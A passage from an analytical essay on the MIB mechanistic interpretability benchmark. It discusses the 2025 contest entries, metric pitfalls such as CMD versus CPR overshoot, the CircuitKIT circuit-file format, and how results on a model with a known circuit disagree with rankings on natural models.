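| EAP-IG (inputs) | CMD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Hybrid ensemble | CMD | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
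| Edge selection | CMD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The ensemble raised average CPR by 15% and left CMD unchanged. Mondorf and colleagues had tuned their edge pruning to minimize CMD minus CPR. Since CMD was already close to 0 and CPR has no upper limit, minimizing the difference mostly meant raising CPR.

The organizers credit Nikankin's team with especially strong CMD scores, but they seem to have compared scores from different test sets. The EAP-IG scores in their tables are identical to the public test scores in the MIB paper, while the entries' scores come from the private test. Against the private EAP-IG scores that Mondorf and colleagues list, edge selection ties on two of the three combinations and loses on the third. The team entered more combinations than anyone else, including some with Gemma and Llama, but I'd want private baselines for those before calling them an improvement.

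The third circuit team scored whole paths through the model rather than single connections. This worked well for IOI on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but badly on Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57.

The causal variable team modified DAS, which can only find linear directions in the activations. One version passes the features through a nonlinear function during training, and the other also adds a small neural network. The biggest gains were on RAVEL, an extra task about facts such as a city's country. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first version raised the average success rate from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries, and from 63% to 72% for languages. It didn't help with the carried 1 (53% compared with 54%).

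More flexible featurizers also make the results harder to trust. If an activation contains the digits 7 and 5 but no carry, a flexible enough featurizer could calculate the carry from the digits. The researcher would then have found a variable that the featurizer computes but the model doesn't use. The organizers warn about this and ask for additional checks.

### Later use, and the 2026 workshop

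Four teams entered, a poor turnout compared with the more than 100 competitors in the drug-trial contest that Donoho describes. Entrants had only 11 weeks, and the organizers suggest that teams may have skipped so many combinations of model and task because they had limited access to GPUs. Still, strong demand for such contests would probably have produced more than a handful of entries.

The benchmark seems to be in more demand than the contest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests an attribution method called RelP on Llama 3.1 and takes the competing methods' scores directly from the MIB paper. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its method with a rival on 12 combinations of model and task, using the public test set.

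Liberman saw something similar in speech recognition, where researchers used the public scoring software far more often than the official tests. Researchers who use MIB don't lose much by staying with the public data. For example, EAP-IG's CPR for GPT-2 small on IOI was 1.85 on the public test and 1.89 on the private one. But researchers who score their own methods can also choose which metric, models and baselines to report.

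BlackboxNLP (2026) ran a Reproducibility Challenge and did not announce a second MIB contest. The challenge asked participants to retest published findings with stronger baselines, other models or other tools such as NNsight and NDIF. The workshop links the challenge to evidence that popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized networks. Most of the 2025 organizers were still involved, so they presumably saw more value in checking old results than in ranking new methods again. The low turnout may also have been a reason.

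### What MIB depends on, and a common file for circuits

MIB would have been much harder to build without the other shared resources. Its natural models are all open-weight, and Hugging Face hosts the data and the leaderboard. The team includes Fiotto-Kaufman and Bau, who work on NNsight, and Michael Hanna, who co-developed circuit-tracer. MIB's IOI baselines for causal variables start from the heads that Wang and colleagues found. MIB has SAE results for Gemma and Llama, the two models with a public SAE suite, but not for Qwen 2.5.

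Even with all this shared, Mondorf and colleagues couldn't exactly reproduce the official baselines on the public test set, and they don't identify the cause.

Part of the problem may be that a circuit file usually contains too little information. MIB accepts either a list of importance scores or nine lists of the circuit's connections, one for each circuit size. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller format as part of CircuitKIT, a library that Lexsi Labs released in July 2026. A CircuitScores file records the scores, whether they are for components or neurons, the model, the task, and the method and its settings. The library can turn this file into a FaithfulnessReport with six kinds of test.

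The settings matter because the ranking of methods can reverse when researchers change what they replace the switched-off components with. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work that found this as their reason for reporting several tests instead of one number. MIB's results show a related effect. EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small had a CMD of 0.03 when found with counterfactual activations and 0.29 when found with averages. MIB always uses counterfactual activations for scoring, so methods that also use them have an advantage.

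CircuitKIT includes 13 methods for finding circuits, six of which its developers have tested on several model families. It can also turn a researcher's own dataset into the paired prompts that most methods need, so people aren't limited to tasks like IOI.

CircuitKIT's license could limit how far the format spreads. The library uses the company's own Lexsi Labs Source Available License, whereas Neuronpedia uses the standard MIT license. Anyone can read CircuitKIT's code, but it's worth checking the terms before building on it. The library also relies on version 2 of TransformerLens, and support for version 3 is still to come.

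### Scoring without an answer key

Nobody knows which connections GPT-2 small uses for IOI, so MIB scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's preference between two answers. A circuit can score well and still be wrong. For example, one that contains the name movers but not their backups could match the full model almost perfectly, because the backups do little while the name movers are working.

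CPR also rewards circuits for overshooting the model's own behavior. The ensemble's winning score of 2.43 means that, on average across sizes, its circuits for GPT-2 small preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model does. Such a circuit may identify helpful components, but it doesn't describe the model well. In a more extreme case from *Slaying the Hydra*, the rival method had the higher CPR mostly because of this overshoot. Its CMD averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the paper's own method. Even MIB's random circuits had a better CMD than the rival method, although they consisted of connections instead of whole heads and MLPs.

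One alternative is to measure how much new circuits overlap with those that people have worked out by hand. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues for measuring faithfulness instead. Hand-made circuits are also an unreliable standard, since the IOI circuit failed the hardest of its own completeness tests.

Mueller and colleagues accept much of the objection. They recommend the scores mainly for comparing methods and acknowledge that the scores can't measure completeness in natural models. They also concede that the models may not implement the algorithms in the causal variable track exactly as assumed, but they argue that a successful swap still shows that a researcher can change the model's behavior predictably.

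MIB's fifth model best addresses the problem of not knowing a model's true circuit. It is a small transformer trained, using InterpBench's approach, to do IOI with a circuit specified in advance, so the connections that belong to the circuit are known. MIB scores a method on this model by its AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small, IOI (CMD, lower is better) |
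|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The two columns disagree badly. Exact patching has the best CMD in the table, but on the known circuit it usually ranks the true connections below the others. A small sample can't fully explain this, because random noise would push the score toward 0.5. EAP with averages is nearly the best at finding the known circuit but has the worst CMD of any real method. EAP-IG with varying inputs, the overall winner on natural models, comes behind plain EAP.

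The known circuit is the only right answer available in the circuit track, and results on it give little support to the ranking from the other models. But it is a single case, and a circuit that people designed and trained into a small model may be quite unlike the ones that form naturally in GPT-2, so this doesn't prove that CMD rewards the wrong circuits. None of the contest's entries has a published score on the known circuit. The most useful addition to the benchmark would be a larger set of models with known circuits, with every entrant required to run on them.

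Researchers can also use known circuits to test explanations. A method can score well on MIB by finding the right connections, even if nobody can say what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench's models to test whether AI agents can explain what each component of a circuit does and how the components work together.
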